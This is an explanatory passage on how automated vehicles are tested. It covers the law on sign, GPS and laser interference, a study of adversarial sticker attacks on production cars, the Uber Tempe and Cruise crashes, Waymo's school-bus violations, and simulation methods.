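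A city can't easily solve this by giving its consent. The federal sign manual, reprinted with state additions in Caltrans' *CA MUTCD 2026 Edition (Draft)* (2025), bars non-standard signs from roads open to the public unless the Federal Highway Administration has approved an experiment. Only the body that runs the road can apply, and it must explain how it expects the new sign to improve on existing ones, so a sign made deliberately harder to read seems unlikely to qualify. In Florida, FDOT's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* adds that the experiment must measure conditions before and after installation. California also requires its own approval, and its draft says experiments normally last between six months and two years, although a sticker test might need only an afternoon.

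The simplest lawful option is to test off public roads. The federal manual does not apply to parking areas or to gated private roads that are always closed to the public. On a track, the tester can buy a stop sign and cover it with anything. A city could also close a street for a day, as cities do for filming. The street is then arguably not open to public travel, but a careful tester would get written confirmation of that from the city.

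The law in England and Wales puts more weight on danger. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere intentionally with traffic equipment, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger of injury or serious damage to property would be obvious to a reasonable person. A tester who covered a sign with stickers at a closed and guarded junction would have a good defence, unless they left the stickers on overnight. Even a harmless sticker may be illegal under the Highways Act 1980, which bans fixing marks to structures on a highway without the highway authority's consent or a reasonable excuse.

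### Satellite navigation

A van whose map lists the stop sign still needs its own position on that map, and satellite navigation is one way to get it. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals with noise. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver reports a false position and the van may place the stop sign at the wrong junction. A robust van would detect that this position no longer matches its camera and wheel-sensor data.

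In the United States, a private tester can't lawfully jam or spoof signals over the air. Section 301 of the Communications Act requires a licence for radio transmissions. Section 333 (*Willful or malicious interference* in the U.S. Code) bars everyone from wilfully interfering with radio stations that the government has authorised or operates, including the GPS satellites. Spoofing is also illegal, as the navigation advocacy group's article *FCC investigates Amazon over alleged marketing of wireless signal jammers* (RNT Foundation, 2024) points out. The FCC, which regulates radio, also prohibits radar jammers, and many automated vehicles carry radar.

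Unlike the rules on signs, these rules also apply on a private track. Radio signals can travel beyond the track, and the FCC warns that jammers can block emergency calls. According to In Compliance's *FCC Reiterates Jammer Prohibition*, the ban covers schools, police departments and state authorities, and only federal agencies can apply for permission to use a jammer.

In 2013 the FCC proposed fining someone about $32,000 for using a GPS jammer. The law firm Kelley Drye knew of no earlier fine on an individual user (*FCC Bypasses Issuing a Warning and Proposes $32,000 Forfeiture to Individual User*). The FCC found several violations in the case, including transmitting without a licence and interfering with authorised communications. RNT Foundation says the FCC's enforcement bureau has shrunk greatly over 20 years, so a tester might not get caught. But a company could hardly use the results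 of an illegal test in its safety case.

Testers can stay within the law by feeding false signals to the receiver through a cable, or by transmitting them inside a shielded room. The US government kept all signals inside cables at its 2025 test event for companies, according to DHS's *Resilient Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Research and Development Update* (2026). The four companies that took part make navigation and timing equipment, not cars. A cable test shows how a receiver responds to false signals, but it is much harder to use one to find out how a van driving on a real street would handle a false position that conflicts with its camera images.

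Open-air jamming and spoofing tests need a government host. The US Department of Homeland Security planned one for autumn 2024, mainly for fixed infrastructure but with some support for ground vehicles, according to RNT Foundation's *DHS Invites Critical Infrastructure to Fall 2024 Spoof-fest* (2023). A group of Norwegian state bodies holds one every year on the Arctic island of Andøya. Their *Jammertest* (2026) states that most countries allow such transmissions only in very special circumstances, mainly military exercises. Mountains shield the Norwegian mainland from the signals, and the nearest neighbour to the west is about 1,000 km away by sea.

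One of the four test areas at Jammertest is for convoys of vehicles. In 2022 the organisers arranged an 8-kilometre driving route for carmakers and others (RNT Foundation, *World's Largest Jammer Test Held in Norway*, 2022). The head of the event told the European Space Agency that the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point (ESA, *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*). Companies can return the next year to test their fixes against the same interference.

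Jammertest gives developers a lawful way to test a whole vehicle, but only for one week in September. Some participants drive up to 3,000 km to get there. A developer that releases new software every few weeks would have to rely on cables and shielded rooms for the rest of the year.

### Lasers aimed at sensors

The law on lasers is less clear, because legislators wrote most of it to protect people's eyes rather than machines' sensors. Aiming a laser pointer at an aircraft is a federal crime in the United States, but no equivalent federal law covers cars. The radio rules do not apply either, because they cover only frequencies below 3,000 GHz, and many car lidars use infrared light at around 330,000 GHz.

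A developer can therefore point a laser at its own van's lidar on a track without special permission, as long as the beam can't injure anyone. Meeting this condition takes some care, because people can't see infrared light and so don't blink or look away when it enters their eyes. On a public road, general laws against endangering or injuring others would apply, as would state laws on pointing lasers at people.

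In Britain, the Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 makes it an offence to direct a laser at a vehicle on a journey if the beam dazzles or distracts the person in control, or is likely to. An invisible beam aimed at a lidar would probably do neither, and a driverless van has nobody on board to dazzle. A prosecutor could instead use section 22A of the Road Traffic Act, which covers dangerous interference with a motor vehicle, but a court would have to decide whether shining light into a sensor counts as interference. A tester with a closed site and a safety plan has little reason to worry about how a court would rule, but a cautious legal department might still refuse to approve the test.

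### Getting into the software

Testers who want to know why a car missed a sign may need to examine its software, which manufacturers usually lock. Section 1201 of US copyright law bars people from breaking such a lock, even on a car they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time and in October 2024 renewed one for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator, work in a setting designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The Librarian also granted a new exemption that lets owners and lessees read their vehicle's operational data, which could help a tester work out when the car began to brake.

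The research exemption covers looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Studying how stickers fool a car fits that description well. But a researcher who unlocks a car's software to find out why the car misses snow-covered signs may be investigating a safety fault that the exemption doesn't cover, because no attacker is involved. The researcher could argue that an attacker might exploit the same weakness, but a court might not agree.

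In the same round, the Librarian refused an exemption for wider research on generative AI systems, such as studies of bias. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their online services, not from the ban on breaking locks. The refusal did not make such research illegal, and no exemption is needed to question a chatbot or watch a car's dashboard, because neither involves breaking a lock.

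Besides copyright law, testers risk breaking the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Car owners can authorise tests of their own cars, but not of the manufacturer's servers or of a robotaxi they are riding in. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but the department can withdraw this policy, state prosecutors don't have to follow it, and companies can still sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was written without a defence for research.

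Manufacturers' terms of use can add further restrictions, such as a ban on taking the software apart. Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, but the manufacturer can sue, and a researcher may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Some companies reduce this risk through disclosure programmes, which invite researchers to report flaws and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. In 2018, for example, Tesla promised not to bring copyright or computer-misuse claims against approved researchers working on registered cars. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and the company decides what researchers may test.

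In 2013, Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to stop academics from publishing a paper on weaknesses in the chip that prevents a car from starting without its key. The academics published it two years later with one sentence removed. The court never ruled that studying the chip was a crime, but the case probably made other universities more cautious.

### Four cars on a rooftop

Outsiders can avoid nearly all of these problems by using their own signs on private ground and leaving the software alone. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether published sticker attacks could hide signs from cars on sale in the United States. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and drove them on the empty roof of a car park. They kept the altered signs out of sight of public roads and reported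 their results to the manufacturers.

The cars had driver assistance that shows recognised signs on the dashboard. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tried two versions of each of three attacks on every pair, for a total of 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. With unaltered signs, the car displayed the sign in all three runs for every pair.

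The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two involved the same car, which missed the altered stop sign in all three runs of each. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%. The papers that introduced them had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on detectors other than the ones used to design the attacks.

### Why did most of the attacks fail?

The cars' memory of signs is a partial explanation. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every trial and cleared it only after passing its location. The kind of tracker described earlier usually drops an object within three seconds.

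With such a memory, an attack has to hide the sign during the whole approach, because one clear look is enough for the car to remember it. Suppose that the approach gives the car m separate chances to recognise the sign, and that the attack defeats each one with probability x. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

xᵐ

If a car remembers any sign it detects and has five chances to detect one, an attack that hides the sign half the time would succeed in only 3% of approaches (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The same memory makes the car more vulnerable to fake signs, because an attack that works half the time has to fool it at least once in five chances, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.

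Wang and colleagues checked this reasoning by filming printed signs outdoors and running six publicly available detectors on the images. On average, the attacks hid the stop sign 39.1% of the time. When the researchers accounted for memory, the estimated success rate fell to 12.6%, much closer to the result for the real cars.

But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it was never fooled, and the car that missed the altered stop signs had memory. The attacks may have transferred badly to most of the cars' detectors, whose design the researchers couldn't inspect. They also couldn't tell why one car was so vulnerable.

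### What the rooftop test leaves unknown

As in Dongchedi's trial, there were too few runs of each combination to say much about it. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs in 5% of cases, and one that works only 37% of the time would succeed in all three equally often. The researchers argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, because the car already has several chances to see the sign as it approaches. But those chances share the same light, sign and camera, so they are not independent evidence. Testing each car already took over two hours, and more runs would have meant testing in different daylight, which strongly affects such attacks.

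The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, it has about 22 chances at the lower speed and 4 at the higher one. An attack with a 90% probability of blocking each chance would succeed in about 10% of approaches at 5 mph (0.9²² ≈ 0.10) and 66% at 30 mph (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). These figures assume independent chances and equally clear images at both speeds, so they only illustrate how much speed could matter.

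The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. They also recorded only what the dashboard displayed, without testing whether a car would have braked, and ran their tests only on sunny afternoons.

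The paper lists five models and says that four of them were tested, but it doesn't identify the car that missed the stop signs. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers to withhold this when they reported the flaw. The agreement gives the company time to fix the problem without publicity, but it prevents owners from knowing whether their own car is affected.

The 5 mph limit was the car park's speed limit, and none of the laws in this section imposed it. The team could have driven the same cars past the same signs at 30 mph on a closed track if it had been able to pay for the track time.

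## May a test put people at risk who have not agreed to it?

The drivers in the rooftop experiment used an empty car park and knew what they were testing. On a public street, everyone near a test vehicle becomes part of the experiment, usually without knowing it. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of a test van has not been told about the risks, has had no chance to refuse and does not stand to benefit from a treatment.

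No developer could get consent from everyone on a street, and ordinary drivers don't ask for it either. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that drivers may fairly expose one another to ordinary traffic risks because those risks are roughly equal and mutual, but that someone who imposes a larger, one-sided risk should pay for the harm. By that reasoning, testing a van as safe as the surrounding traffic wrongs pedestrians no more than ordinary driving does. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, such a van would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 miles. A van ten times as dangerous would have a 1 in 180 chance, and pedestrians would get nothing in return for the extra risk. The developer often can't tell beforehand how dangerous its van is, which is one reason to run the test.

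### Why ethics boards rarely see road tests

In the United States, whether an ethics board must review a study depends mainly on who funds it and what it is about. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule cover research conducted or funded by certain federal departments, including the Department of Transportation. The Food and Drug Administration separately requires review of drug and medical-device trials, even when a company pays for them. No equivalent rule covers cars, so a company that tests its own van with its own money normally needs no ethics review.

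A university team with a federal grant has to consult its institutional review board, but the board may not consider the risk to pedestrians. The Common Rule protects "human subjects", roughly people whom researchers learn about by interacting with them, changing their surroundings or using their private information. A safety driver counts if the team studies how the driver reacts. A pedestrian the test vehicle only passes probably doesn't, though the case for counting pedestrians is stronger if the team records how they respond.

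Review would not necessarily stop road tests. A board can waive consent if, among other conditions, asking for it is impracticable and the study adds no more risk than people meet in daily life, including when they cross the road. For some emergency treatments, where patients are too ill to consent, US rules require researchers to consult the community and publish their plans beforehand. A developer could do the same before a road test. A board would also ask whether the team could learn the same thing with less risk to others. Nobody outside Uber had to ask that before its cars drove in Tempe, Arizona.

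### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The modified Volvo was driving itself with one safety driver behind the wheel. Its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

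| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
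| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path from her movement when its classification was least certain. It instead treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

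When the software finally placed Herzberg in the car's path, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at once, at the system's limit of 7 m/s² and with the quicker onset Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph.

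The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a contributing factor.

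Uber had removed most of the protection against an inattentive driver. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Managers rarely checked the footage from the driver-facing camera in each car, but the checks they made over about ten months caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings. The division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

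The risk to Herzberg was also largely unnecessary. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies on a closed track to train operators for that situation. But its software did not include crossing mid-block among a pedestrian's possible goals. A few track runs with a dummy pushing a bicycle could have exposed this fault without endangering anyone.

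### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for mid-block crossings, and braked without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation was a weak test because the engineers already knew the scenario they had to fix.

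Regulators changed less. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing automated vehicles on public roads, and that Arizona have experts review each application. NHTSA still does not require a self-assessment before an ordinary supervised test, and Arizona still requires very little.

A year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone" because the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure. Vasquez broke the rules, but the Uber managers who decided how many people sat in the car and whether its emergency brakes worked faced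 no charges.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided how to divide liability between the company and the safety driver. If the family had sued, they would have had to prove fault, and Arizona law would have let a jury reduce the damages because of where Herzberg crossed the road. US law also bars claimants from using the NTSB's report, the fullest public account of what went wrong, as evidence in a suit for damages.

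### What Cruise left out

A driverless car has no safety driver to blame for a crash. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her (Fortune, 2024). Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a minor collision, but here it was more harmful than staying still.

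In its first communications, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. On October 3, staff tried to show officials a video that included the car dragging her, but internet problems interrupted some of the calls. Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. According to a summary Cruise published, the law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, which appeared only in its 30-day report. California's Public Utilities Commission accused the company of withholding both the dragging and the video, according to InsideEVs.

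In 2024, Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to the commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report. Its settlement with the injured woman was reportedly worth between $8 million and $12 million.

Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more than the $1.5 million fine. California's DMV suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then halted its fleet nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive resigned that November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Other developers could see that they might lose their company if they hid a failure, which is a stronger incentive for honesty than a fine of that size.

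Neither crash produced a court ruling on who is liable when test software injures someone. California already required testers to carry $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover before both crashes. Cruise reportedly settled with a single survivor for more than that, so a start-up with the minimum cover might have been unable to pay. Police in California previously had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, but a law passed in 2024 lets them issue a notice to the manufacturer.

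### Would waiting cost more lives?

The main argument for accepting some risk is that human drivers kill people every day. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, made this case by comparing the release of automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covered hundreds of scenarios that varied how quickly people adopted the vehicles and how quickly the vehicles improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, sometimes more than half a million over 30 years.

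A simplified version shows the reason for the result. It assumes that 32,719 people would otherwise die on US roads every year, as in 2013, and that automated vehicles take over all driving as soon as they go on sale. Vehicles that are 10% safer would then prevent 3,272 deaths a year, and vehicles that are 90% safer would prevent 29,447. If the 90% safer vehicles arrive in ten years either way, selling the 10% safer ones now saves about 32,700 lives over those ten years.

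Early release could also change when the better vehicle arrives. Each year of delay would cost 29,447 − 3,272 = 26,175 lives, so a delay of 15 months would cancel the entire gain:

32,720 / 26,175 = 1.25 years

Kalra and Groves expect road experience to speed up improvement. If it brought the better vehicle forward by a year, early release would save another 26,000 lives. A serious crash could instead slow improvement. Uber lost nine months of road testing after its crash in Tempe, and Cruise never recovered from its own. But Waymo kept expanding, so one company's failure need not hold back the whole industry.

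A regulator also cannot check in advance whether a vehicle meets the 10% threshold. If deaths are the measure, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that a vehicle 10% safer than human drivers is safer, according to the formula for comparing the two. A regulator who followed RAND's advice would therefore have to rely on injury data, simulation and judgement, and might approve a vehicle that is worse than a human driver.

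Even a correct average can fail to show who bears the risk. Pedestrians made up about 14% of US road deaths in 2013. A vehicle that cut everyone else's deaths by 20% but raised pedestrian deaths by 50% would still reduce total road deaths by about 10%. Its passengers would choose to ride in it and get most of the benefit, while pedestrians would face more danger without having agreed to it. Kalra and Groves count lives and do not try to settle whether this is fair.

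Their argument also concerns vehicles that are already safer than humans, so it doesn't directly justify testing vehicles that aren't. A defender of testing could reply that safer vehicles will never exist without road tests, and that introducing even the 10% vehicle one day earlier would save about nine lives. This reply is persuasive for faults that only real traffic reveals, but it doesn't justify putting the public at risk to find faults that a track test with a dummy would have revealed.

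### School buses in Austin

Waymo has the best safety record of any robotaxi company, and its service in Austin, Texas, shows how a fleet can get worse at one task while in use. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached the fleet widely in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

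NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. Waymo installed a fix on its cars between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles. The company linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions.

By November 20, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the fix, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. each day until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined,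 saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

In early December, the district offered its buses and a car park for tests. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses of different makes, and staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo asked. Two or three more violations followed. A session like this costs little, endangers no children and can show whether the cars recognise the lights and stop arms of different buses. It is less useful for finding out how a car behaves in moving traffic when other drivers ignore the bus. Waymo could have held such a session before its cars encountered any children in Austin.

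Testing in the car park would not have revealed the cause of the January 12, 2026, violation. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

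### Did the fix work?

The November update did not end the violations. The district's count rose from 19 on November 20 to 24 by mid-January. Allowing for holidays, that is five violations in about five weeks of school, compared with 7.5 expected at the old rate. Even at the old rate, there would be five or fewer about 24% of the time by chance, so the count doesn't show that the update made any difference. The update may still have fixed the fault it targeted, because the remote worker's mistake was a different problem.

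Talk1370 (2026), an Austin radio station, reported another violation on March 25. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential.

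Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). At one citation a week, a gap of roughly 20 school weeks would almost never happen by chance, so later changes have probably helped. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the problem is solved.

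Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.7% of that. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met a stopped bus, and Waymo has not published that share.

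Nobody had asked for Herzberg's consent in Tempe. In Austin, a public body responsible for the children objected, but it could not enforce its objection because Texas leaves the regulation of automated vehicles to the state. Stopping for more than eight hours a day would have been a heavy burden for Waymo, but Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* suggests that the company could have put safety drivers in its cars. Using them during bus hours would have kept the service running and given each car someone who could brake, provided that Waymo also checked that they were watching the road.

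## How does simulation stand in for physical tests?

Developers can find many faults in simulation before they test a vehicle on the road, and they can test on a far larger scale. By 2021, Waymo's cars had driven over 20 million miles on real roads and over 15 billion in simulation, according to *eCAV* (Landle, Amarnath and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a simulation platform for automated vehicles.

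### One run, step by step

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the van stops at a half-covered stop sign when a cyclist is about to cross. An engineer first writes a scenario file that specifies the road layout, the weather, each road user's starting position and speed, and the trigger for each event. For example, the cyclist might set off when the van is 40 metres away.

Engineers can automate part of the work of writing simulated tests. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) used a language model to turn plain-English descriptions of hazards into code for CARLA, a free driving simulator. Of 200 generated scripts, 94.2% had correct syntax. The scripts scored 91.5% for matching their descriptions, so someone still has to check that each one tests the intended hazard.

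The simulator then advances in small steps. If a step covers a twentieth of a second, a van at 30 mph moves 67 centimetres in each one. Every step has the same sequence:

1. The simulator generates the data that the van's cameras, lidar and radar would record from its current position.
2. The driving software processes the data and returns steering, throttle and braking commands.
3. The simulator calculates how the van responds, given its weight, its tyres and the grip of the road, and moves the cyclist and everyone else.
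4. The simulator logs positions, speeds and any collision.

After the last step, a program scores the run from the log. It checks whether the van crossed the stop line, and it can also calculate the time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. A van 20 metres from the cyclist and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

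In the platform that Landle and colleagues built, the simulated clock waits at each step until every vehicle's software has finished. A slow computer running the simulation therefore doesn't distort the result, but the test also can't show whether a van would brake late because its own computer is slow. Engineers have to add that delay to the simulation or connect the van's real hardware to find the fault.

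Generating and processing sensor data takes so much computing that engineers often skip it and give the software a list of objects instead, such as "stop sign, 35 metres ahead". On the same computers, the platform could run up to 256 vehicles without sensor processing but only 64 with it. An object list is good enough for testing how the van plans its path around a cyclist, but it makes the stop-sign test pointless because the list includes the sign however much snow is on it. Engineers can delete the sign from the list some of the time, as Wang and colleagues did, but they first have to measure how often the real detector misses it.

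### Four kinds of simulated world

| Type of simulation | What engineers can vary | What the simulator must invent |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The driving software | Nothing, so nobody reacts to the van |
| Physics-based simulator | Anything that someone has modelled | How everything looks, moves and reflects |
| Neural reconstruction | The van's path, within limits, and some objects | Surfaces that the original recording missed |
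| Generative world model | Almost anything an engineer can describe | Every detail that the engineer leaves open |

Log replay uses recordings of earlier drives. Some developers let the simulated vehicle choose its own path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated vehicle brakes earlier than the original vehicle did, the car behind doesn't respond and may hit it, so the simulator reports a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

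In a physics-based simulator such as CARLA, other road users can respond to the vehicle being tested, but programmers have to supply all the rules. An engineer can set the fog to any density, but the fog will weaken the lidar signal only if someone has programmed that effect. Programmers must also model how wet snow clings to a sign and how a nervous cyclist hesitates.

Neural reconstruction turns a recorded drive into a copy of the street that a simulated van can drive through. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a huge number of small coloured blobs. A computer adjusts the blobs until pictures of them match the recorded images, and can then draw the street from a new position. The copy can look very realistic near the original route. But the recording doesn't show the far side of a parked lorry, so the picture gets worse if the simulated van drives round it.

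A generative world model is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes look and change, and generates new sensor data as a simulated vehicle moves. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one that Waymo adapted from Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, Genie 3. Waymo's version produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the vehicle's route, rearrange the road and other traffic, or type an instruction to change the weather. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

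Waymo says its model stays realistic on routes where reconstructions break down, but its announcement supports this with videos and no measurements. The simulated lidar data need the most scrutiny because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no lidar, and Waymo had to train it further to produce them. If no Waymo car has ever scanned an elephant, for example, engineers can't compare the simulated scan with a real one.

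Simulated snow is relatively easy to check because cars can record real snow. But an instruction to "add snow" doesn't specify how much of each letter on a stop sign should remain visible. The world model fills in that detail, which may determine whether an autonomous van stops.

### Which runs are worth trying?

Simulated runs are cheap, but the number of possible runs is still very large. Chandra Shekar and Arab varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the approach angle, the distance and the moment of appearance, which gave 15,120 possible combinations. After more than 1,000 runs, they reported 100% coverage because each value had appeared at least once, but nine well-chosen runs would have given the same result. A more useful figure is that they had tested 87% of the combinations they considered critical.

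The simplest approach is random sampling, in which a program draws each condition about as often as it occurs in reality. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on software from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. In their simulated test, a car cut in front of the truck while random errors disturbed the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. By the zero-failure formula, it could still crash in as many as one in 670 such encounters. A simple driving model from academic research crashed in 40% of its runs, so a search method that works well on academic software may struggle with a commercial system.

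Engineers can save time by testing variations of situations that almost went wrong. Foresee, a tool by Naziri and colleagues, starts with a simulated drive that ended safely. It uses everyone's position, speed and direction to find moments when another road user came close to the car's path. It then extracts a few seconds around each moment, swaps the other vehicle for a different model or changes its steering, and reruns the clip.

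The researchers ran 34,416 simulations in CARLA and recorded more than 609 failures. With ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per drive, Foresee exposed about 122 collisions. Altering randomly chosen moments in the same way exposed about 53, so Foresee found 128.70% more. Most of the gain came from InterFuser, one of the two driving systems tested, where Foresee found 94 collisions and random selection found 33. For TransFuser, the totals were 28 and 21.

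Foresee also missed many failures. It found 94 collisions in 6.4 hours, but when the researchers tried every second of InterFuser's drives, they found 233 in 66.5 hours. A developer looking for faults to fix would probably accept missing some to save that much time. But Foresee chooses the other vehicle's new steering angle at random from the simulator's full range, so some of its collisions may involve swerves that real drivers hardly ever make.

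Searches can also start from real crashes. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reconstructed scenarios from a Chinese crash database and varied them to test Baidu's Apollo software. The adaptive search covered far more of the dangerous variations than random testing did.

Warner and colleagues used two search methods that learn from each run. One, adaptive stress testing, trains a program to choose errors that cause a collision and rewards it more for more plausible errors. After 1,000 training runs, the program made the truck crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per crash. But the failures it found were similar to each other and depended on very improbable errors.

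The other method trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce sets of errors that bring the vehicles closer together. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, at 52 cents each, but the crashes were more varied and needed less unusual errors. In four of the nine, the truck's brakes could not have prevented the crash. The other five were failures of the planning software, which Torc's engineers could work on fixing.

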